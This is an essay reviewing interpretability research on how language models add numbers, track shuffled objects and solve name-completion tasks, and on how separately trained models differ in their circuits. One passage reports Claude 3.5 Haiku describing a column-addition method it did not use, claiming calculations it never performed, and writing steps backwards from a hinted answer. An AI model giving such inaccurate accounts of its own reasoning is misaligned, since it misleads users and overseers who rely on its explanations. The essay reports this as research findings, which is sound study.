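Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how the models represent numbers, before asking how they add them. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and found waves in its activations that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100 there was also a steady drift in one direction. They added a wave of period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the path of a spiral staircase, and this "generalized" helix has four circles sharing one line:

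$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T_1, \ldots, T_4$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. (The superscript *T* outside the brackets only turns the row of numbers into a column.) *B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers, and the fitted matrix *C* converts it into the thousands of activations that the model uses for *a*. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 36 and 46 fall at the same point. On the circle of period 100, they are 36° apart.

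The models had to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on GPT-J's activations to test whether it uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. They gave the model one sum, replaced its activations for the first number with the helix's approximation of those for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the different number's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing the activations entirely.

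In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, attention heads first copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. The researchers identify this process with the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle has 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

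Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the same cosine identity as the Clock, but did not find the multiplications it requires. They still take a helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock. That seems too strong, because a network can produce such a representation in other ways. The small Pizza networks, for instance, double the angle of a midpoint. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention this case, and allow that the Clock may be one method among several in a language model. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

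### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest, because a neuron that reads a helix can look exactly like a heuristic. Suppose a neuron receives three waves from the helix of the sum *s*:

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{5} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{2}.$$

The total is 3 whenever *s* ends in 5 and never more than 0.5 otherwise. If the neuron responds only to totals above 1, it is active exactly when *s* ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading three circles of the helix. Similarly, for sums of two-digit numbers, a neuron that favours answers from 50 to 80 can combine the wave of period 100, which peaks at both 65 and 165, with the straight line, which distinguishes 65 from 165.

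Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether neurons in GPT-J fit this description. They found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a fitted combination of lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Reading the helix therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what these neurons contribute.

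The errors fit both accounts. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, which counts against a failure to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the model's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so that the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one also score well. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its rules for the last digit were precise and its rules for the answer's range were imprecise.

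The accounts differ about what happens between the input numbers and the neurons that favour particular answers. If the models rotate a helix, one operation locates the sum for every pair of numbers, and the later neurons only read off the result. If the models use only heuristics, there is no such operation, and each rule picks out its own pattern. Nobody has isolated this step, so the evidence doesn't show which account is right. Even if it did, whether the two descriptions counted as one algorithm would depend on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

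The studies also used different number ranges and prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave the models only the problem. On addition, GPT-J got 23% right and Pythia-6.9B 30%, far below the 80.5% and 77.2% they got in the helix study, which used smaller numbers and included an instruction in the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the instruction helped considerably, and that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. GPT-J therefore got most sums right in one study and most wrong in the other, and it may not have reached its correct answers in the same way in both.

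The helix also does not work equally well for every operation. It did better than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions, nine, on addition and subtraction, but worse on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation. The heuristic account covers all four basic operations, though with partly different neurons for each. At present, the bag of heuristics describes arithmetic more broadly, although the helix describes addition more exactly.

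### Rough and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million *features*, units that are easier to interpret, replace the neurons. They then traced how these features influenced one another in computing 36 + 59.

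Two paths run in parallel. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The output combines the two paths to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path contains a carry. The last-digit path has the same function as the helix's period-10 circle, and the rough path has the same function as its line and period-100 circle.

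The key components on both paths are what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, which link a pair of inputs to a property of their sum. The feature for 6 and 9 is part of a memorised table of one-digit sums, much like the one children learn. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model therefore uses the same component for additions that aren't written as arithmetic problems, which would be surprising if it had only memorised answers to problems in a standard format.

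When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described column addition with a carried 1. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to its own workings. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about which realizer it uses, and in this case it would have pointed to the wrong one.

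The tracing relies on a copy that reproduces the original model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions on the original model are better evidence, but the detailed map covers only one sum.

### Comparisons across formats and models

Even a single model can solve a calculation in one format but not in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It solved 96.9% as Python code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. They then asked whether this model and two smaller ones use a separate mechanism for each format.

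Naganna and colleagues looked for heuristic neurons that were important in all three formats. For problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, they then transplanted these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With neurons selected from the top 50 per layer in each format, the transplants corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Transplants into randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

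The transplant may simply copy a finished answer into the failed run, because it covers the layers in which the answer first becomes readable. The result would then show that the formats share a way of encoding the answer, but not necessarily a way of computing it. The shared neurons may also work differently across formats, since for addition problems only 53.9% of them were classified as implementing exactly the same types of heuristic in all three.

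*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of models and found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including older word lists that cannot do arithmetic. The waves appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so finding them in a model is not evidence that it can use them.

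A stricter test is whether a simple probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text had a stronger wave of period 10 but scored at chance. Fu and colleagues explain that numbers with the same last digit were so widely scattered in the LSTM that the ten groups overlapped. The helix account still holds because it rests on interventions as well as waves, but two models with the same waves need not share a mechanism.

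Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the models' representations varied with the training method and even with the random starting weights. With one training method, a model generalised to new sums from one set of starting weights but never did from another. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took up several tokens, all the models learned representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer then holds three digits, so producing it amounts to addition modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. The way a model splits numbers into tokens can therefore affect whether separately trained models converge on one representation.

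### Models that split numbers into digits

Some language models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, read every digit as a separate token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that such a model needs extra steps to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to it, because the methods people use depend on separating numbers into digits. Quirke and Barez (2023) give some idea of what to expect in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, an early study in which they trained a small, one-layer transformer on addition. They found that it calculates each digit in a parallel stream, with different algorithms for different positions.

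People doing column addition start on the right, so they have each carry when they need it. A language model writes the answer digit by digit from the left, so it must choose the first digit before writing any of the columns that might carry into it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, deals with this. It had to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. They define a *carry potential* for each position *p*, which adds up the columns to its right with decreasing weight:

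$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \geq 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the total of the digits in the column *j* places to the right. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and the carry makes it 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

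In the model's last layer, activations with the same column total lie along a path, ordered by their carry potential. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If so, mistakes should be most common when the potential is close to a whole number, which is what they report. In 347 + 252, for example, the potential at the hundreds digit is 0.99, so a slight overestimate would turn 599 into 699.

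The evidence comes mostly from activation maps and probes, so it does not establish how the model calculates the potential. The errors still suggest a different realizer from GPT-J's, because Qwen3-4B's mistakes come from misjudged carries, whereas GPT-J's had no detectable connection with carrying. The comparison is loose, since adding three ten-digit numbers is much harder than adding two small ones. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper that discusses both the heuristic and the digit-by-digit accounts, treats a unified explanation as an open problem.

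### Written working and calculators

All these mechanisms operate inside the model before it writes the answer or its next digit. A model can also write out the steps. It might write that 6 and 9 make 15, so it puts down 5 and carries 1, and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Each step it writes becomes part of its input, so the carry is now a digit in the text. The internal mechanism still has to supply the one-digit sums, but the overall procedure is column addition, the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described but had not used.

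However, written steps don't always produce the answer that follows them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, its features showed the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. For addition, a researcher could test the written steps without examining the model's internals, by changing the carried 1 in the text to a 0. If the answer depends on the written steps, the model's answer to 36 + 59 should change from 95 to 85.

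When a model uses a calculator, another program does the addition. The model has to recognise that the problem calls for a sum, copy the numbers correctly and report the result. Ten-digit numbers are then barely harder than two-digit ones, and the likely mistakes are a miscopied digit or the wrong operation. It is less clear that the model itself can add. Harding and Sharadin's account lets an evaluator specify background conditions, and access to a calculator could be one of them. The model would then have the capability under that condition, even if it could not add without the calculator.

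Internal calculation, written working and a calculator are therefore three separate mechanisms for addition, and one model may have all of them. If a test permits all three, an evaluator can't tell from the score which one the model used. To find out, the evaluator has to test the model without a calculator or written steps, then restore each in turn.

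## Tracking the order of shuffled objects

It is still unclear whether models that get the same sums right use different algorithms. The evidence is better for tracking shuffled objects, a task like following the cups in a shell game. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on long series of rearrangements of three or five objects to predict the objects' order after each rearrangement. Some models learned one procedure and some learned another, even when they differed only in the order of their training examples.

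A model has to keep track of a changing state to follow a program, a story or a board game. Li and colleagues chose permutations because a wide class of such problems, including evaluating logical expressions, reduces to tracking the order of five or more objects.

### Odd and even rearrangements

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Any permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its *parity* is odd or even, matching the number of swaps. Turning ABC into BAC takes one swap, so it is odd. Turning ABC into BCA takes two, first A with B and then A with C, so it is even. Every longer series of swaps from ABC to BCA also has an even number of them.

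Parity is much easier for a model to track than order, because it doesn't depend on which move came first. The model only has to count the odd moves, since an odd number of them always leaves the objects in an odd order. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible orders. With three objects, the even orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the odd ones are ACB, BAC and CBA. With five objects, there are 60 of each.

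Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through these four moves.

| Move | Instruction | Parity of the move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | Odd | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two | Odd | BCA |
| 3 | Move the first to the end | Even | CAB |
| 4 | Swap the first two | Odd | ACB |

The table tracks the objects one move at a time, as a person might. A transformer can't easily do this, because each layer works only with what earlier layers have produced. At one move per layer, 100 moves would need 100 layers, and Pythia-160M, the main model in the study, has 12.

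### The associative algorithm

Two successive moves always amount to a single move, which a model can work out without knowing the order of the objects. The *associative algorithm* uses this to combine neighbouring moves in a tree.

In the example, moves 1 and 2 turn any order xyz into yxz and then yzx, so together they move the first object to the end. Moves 3 and 4 turn xyz into yzx and then zyx, so together they swap the first and last objects. One layer can combine both pairs of moves at once, and the next layer combines the two results. Moving the first object to the end turns xyz into yzx, and swapping the first and last then gives xzy, so all four moves together swap the last two objects. This turns ABC into ACB, as in the table.

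The model has to predict the order after every move, so it does this at every position in the sequence. If $h_{t,l}$ is the combined move stored at position *t* after layer *l*, then

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1},$$

where writing two moves side by side means doing the left one first. Each layer doubles the number of moves that a position covers. Two layers are enough for four moves, and seven are enough for 100, because 2⁷ is 128.

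### The parity-associative algorithm

The *parity-associative algorithm* begins with the shortcut. In its early layers, the model counts the odd moves. The example has three, so the final order is odd and must be ACB, BAC or CBA.

The model then has to choose among the three odd orders, which it could do by finding the object that ends up last. Moves 1 and 2 together take the object in second place and put it first. Moves 3 and 4 together take the object in first place and put it last. B began in second place, so it ends up last, and the only odd order ending in B is ACB.

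Li and colleagues present evidence that this second stage also combines moves in a tree, but they otherwise leave open how models carry it out. In models trained on three objects, the internal representations of the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at the corners of one triangle and the odd orders at the corners of the other. The edges between the triangles paired each even order with an odd one, and these pairings varied from model to model. Models that use the parity-associative algorithm may therefore still differ in how they represent information about the order beyond its parity.

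### Two patterns inside the models

For both three and five objects, Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 moves. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from a Pythia-160M that had already been trained to predict ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some starting from random weights.

To find out which algorithm a model had learned, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations from the first move up to some later position. In the associative algorithm, each layer merges the first move into a combined move that covers a longer stretch of the sequence, so the stretch they need to replace to change the final answer should grow exponentially with depth. They found this pattern in some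 models.

In other models, this pattern appeared only when the two first moves had the same parity. When the parities differed, replacing activations beyond the first few layers produced answers with the wrong parity. These models had already sent the parity to the final position by roughly layers 3 to 5, so later replacements could not change it.

Probes divided the models into the same two groups. In models with the second pattern, a probe could read the parity of the current order from early layers. At around the second layer of a model trained on three objects, a probe for the order itself assigned the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the activations narrow the order down to three possibilities. In models with the first pattern, probes could read parity only from the last layer or not at all.

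The second group also had attention heads that gave more weight to odd moves than to even ones. In a parity-associative model trained on three objects, the clearest such head did this at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The closest match in an associative model did so at 3%.

Li and colleagues point out that a model running some other procedure could produce the same patterns, but patching and probing always agreed about which group a model belonged to. The two accounts of addition in GPT-J describe much the same neurons in different terms. Here, the same methods give different results on different models, which would be hard to explain as only a difference of description.

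### Longer sequences

Both kinds of model are almost perfectly accurate up to about the length they were trained on, then get sharply worse beyond some length. In associative models, accuracy on the order and accuracy on its parity fall below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on parity holds up to longer lengths, so over a range of lengths the model often gives a wrong order with the right parity. Associative models generally stay accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models do.

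In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 moves of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 moves. Two had learned the associative algorithm and could extend it to 50 moves, while the three parity-associative models could not. Their identical scores on 25 moves would therefore have been a poor predictor of how each would do on 50.

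### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Even models with the same architecture and starting weights could learn different algorithms if they saw the training examples in a different order.

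Which algorithm a model will learn is visible early in training. Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn to get the parity right over all 100 moves, and only then learn the order. The others improve on both together, and tend to learn faster and finish with lower error.

Training on an intermediate task can influence which algorithm a model learns. When the researchers first trained pretrained Pythia models to predict parity alone, the models consistently went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm instead of the associative one they usually learn. To favour the associative algorithm, the researchers used artificial documents whose only "words" were the six permutations of three objects. Certain words tended to occur together, as they do in documents about real topics. Models that began with random weights and learned to predict the next word in these documents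 always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Documents made of random words had no effect, so extra training alone was not the cause. It isn't obvious why the artificial topics favour the associative algorithm.

### Models that learn only part of the order

Some models never get beyond parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from random weights on 100-move sequences and examined their answers from the 17th move onwards. With five objects, the models got the parity right between 79% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the run. When the parity was right, they gave the right order only 1.65% of the time, almost exactly what guessing among the 60 orders of that parity would give. An evaluator who counted only fully correct answers could hardly tell such a model from one that had learned nothing. The transformers had three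 or four layers, and the associative algorithm, in the form described above, covers only 16 moves in four layers, so depth may be part of the reason they stopped at parity.

Zhang and Li also trained recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update an internal memory. Three GRUs, one type of recurrent network, first learned the parity, then also the position of one object, then the position of a second. Two of them later tracked the full order almost perfectly. Three LSTMs, another type, were trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), and each learned in a different way. One skipped the parity stage and ended with perfect accuracy, while the other two ended near 50%.

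A single model may also contain several solutions. Results on five-object permutations in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. The associative algorithm's tree, by contrast, would work for any length that the model has enough layers to cover.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Researchers had noticed the effects of chance in training some years earlier, on a task with ordinary English sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies began with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples, but they differed in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final component that chooses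 the label.

On 9,815 new pairs of the same kind as the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also tended to agree on individual pairs. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to detect the heuristic that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. In each category below, the first sentence never implies the second, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

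| Type of sentence | Example of a false implication | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
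| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every copy failed on passives, so chance did not affect all types equally. On the other four types, one copy could be almost always wrong while another with nearly the same standard test score was right about two thirds of the time or more.

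These differences in behaviour don't establish that the copies had different mechanisms. Two copies might do the same calculation but require different amounts of evidence before deciding that one sentence implies another. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found some evidence against this by blending the weights of pairs of McCoy and colleagues' copies. The copies fell into two groups. Blends within a group still did well on ordinary examples, but blends across the groups did worse. The larger group was sensitive to grammatical structure, and the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. Juneja and colleagues did not trace how either group reaches its answers, and the groups also differed slightly on the standard test. Still, the weaker results from blending across groups suggest that training had led to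 two separate solutions rather than one solution with random variation.

### Chance in other training runs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately set up a similar choice in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings similar to the training examples. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A few one-layer models accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on strings like the training examples, where it often gives the wrong answer. Depth and a setting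 that penalises large weights influenced the outcome most, but the random seed also mattered.

The researchers could often predict how a model would handle unfamiliar strings from its attention on familiar ones. Models with heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule usually followed that rule. But when the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of these heads followed the rule less well, and models with another type followed it better. The second type had apparently made it harder for models to follow the rule, even though models that had it usually did. Models that follow the same rule can therefore have similar-looking parts with opposite effects.

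Training outcomes are not always more predictable for larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models to turn English statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each design. The training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. For "The dog that can swim will bark", only the second rule gives a correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" On such sentences, most three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. In another experiment, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits split into successes and failures on 40-digit numbers.

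On multiple-choice exam questions, however, using a larger model did remove the split. Zhao and colleagues replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights 80 times and retrained the model each time. Only some versions learned to answer in the required format, while all versions of a model three times the size learned the format from the same data.

Studies of ordinary text prediction also find more agreement between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that most developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds become more alike late in training, but those of smaller models never do. Agreement is greater for frequent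 words than for rare ones.

Agreement on typical text is compatible with the BERT results, since the copies of BERT also agreed on familiar examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same contrast in six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, where the version that had done best on the first set did worst.

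Most of these studies inferred differences between runs from answers to unfamiliar inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for differences inside models doing the same familiar task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. It compared five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that again differed only in their seed, and tested every combination of 14 influential attention heads in each. Some models needed two heads to meet a fixed standard of performance and others needed three. In one language model, the number rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training.

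## Several circuits for one task, within a model and across model families

Researchers call this name-completion task *indirect-object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The task has become the standard test case for circuit-finding methods, and two studies from 2026 used it to test whether a capability has a single circuit. One looked for several circuits inside one model, and the other compared models from different families.

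### The circuit first found in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, completes such sentences. The model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the output, replacing one attention head's activations at a time with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap between the two names' scores shrank.

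They concluded that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* look back to the first "John" and record its position. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the *name-mover heads* away from "John". These heads then look mostly at "Mary" and copy it to the output.

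Other heads have supporting roles. *Previous-token heads* record which word came before each word, which gives the model a second way to detect the repetition. *Negative name movers* lower the score of whatever name they attend to. The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

By itself, the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the names' scores. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit far more than the full model, or the reverse, so the circuit was incomplete. They illustrated the problem with a hypothetical model that has two identical circuits in parallel, each sufficient for the task. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism.

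### Several circuits in one model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) challenges the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, its name for the assumption that each function of a language model has a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism. The paper's circuits consist of *edges*, the connections between a model's components. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges. A search gives each edge a switch and adjusts the switches to minimize a weighted sum of four penalties.

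The first three penalties are for wrong answers, for keeping many edges, and for leaving out edges that could do the task without the circuit. The fourth, which is new, is for reusing edges from an earlier search. Edges outside the circuit transmit only zeros, so the circuit has to work alone. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that passes this stricter test a *sheaf*.

Chen and colleagues found two such circuits for the indirect-object task, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, each just under 4% of the total. Both chose the right name every time. The model was right 46.2% of the time without the first circuit and 45.8% without the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

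Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. On the other benchmarks, which test grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate. Searches in Pythia-160M also found varied circuits, but those for the indirect-object task were only about 80% accurate.

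The overlap depends heavily on how one measures it. Without the penalty for reusing edges, two searches that differed only in their random seed found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. The two circuits with 4.1% edge overlap share 64.2% of their heads and MLP layers, so they mostly connect the same parts in different ways.

### Many mechanisms or a permissive search

A search can find many circuits without finding many mechanisms. The intact model processes a given sentence in only one way, and a search that tests only whether a circuit chooses correctly between two names may accept many partial copies of that process. Chen and colleagues' results with a different search method support this suspicion. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's full set of next-word predictions.

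Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. But in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model, disabling one circuit leaves the other working. In Chen and colleagues' model, removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet performance still drops to chance. Either both circuits depend on the edges they share, or the other remaining edges overwhelm the second circuit's output. In both cases, the model lacks two independent mechanisms for the task.

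The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits support the same conclusion. From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to a single head, then to the output. That head appears to be one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which suggests a simple explanation. The three edges omit the inputs that determine which words the head attends to, so it should attend equally to every word and lower each name's score according to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice, so Mary ends up with the higher score. If so, the three-edge circuit solves the task by counting, whereas in the intact model the same head attends to particular words. Cutting a circuit out of a model can therefore create a procedure that the model does not normally use.

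Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not an essential core, but for the full task the edges look more like a shared core than they allow. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Searches that could not use the three edges failed to find a good circuit for the full task and succeeded only after the researchers split the task by the order of the names. With the order fixed, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit can be right without detecting which name is repeated.

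Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every possible circuit in small networks, so the variety they found can't be an accident of imperfect searching. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that got every answer right.

The researchers then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, giving more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for internal states that behave like their variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

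As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the number, up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

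Bad luck in the search therefore doesn't fully explain why there are so many circuits. But all 85 circuits belong to one trained network with one fixed response to each input, so the counts show how many explanations meet the usual standards, not how many mechanisms the network has. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each is useful for prediction or control. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter standards, such as a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out.

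Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument based on the number of possible circuits. There are so many ways to choose a thousand edges from 32,500 that some very different choices must have nearly the same total effect on the output. If that effect is also close enough to the full model's, both choices give the same answers. The theorem assumes this closeness without proving it. Even if the assumption holds, the argument depends only on the large number of subsets and would apply to a model with a single mechanism. The evidence for two algorithms in the models that track shuffled objects was better, because the same experiment gave different results on separately trained networks.

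### Three models with about a billion weights

Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026) compared separately trained models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each have about a billion weights. OLMoE 1B-7B has seven billion, divided among "experts", and uses about one billion of them for each word. These models are much larger than GPT-2 small but very small by current standards.

Xu tested each model on four tasks, giving twelve combinations of model and task. Besides the indirect-object task, the models had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and recall which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu grouped attention heads by which positions they attend to, ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, he repeated this with random heads in the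 same layers. The table shows the groups that mattered most, with the change in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
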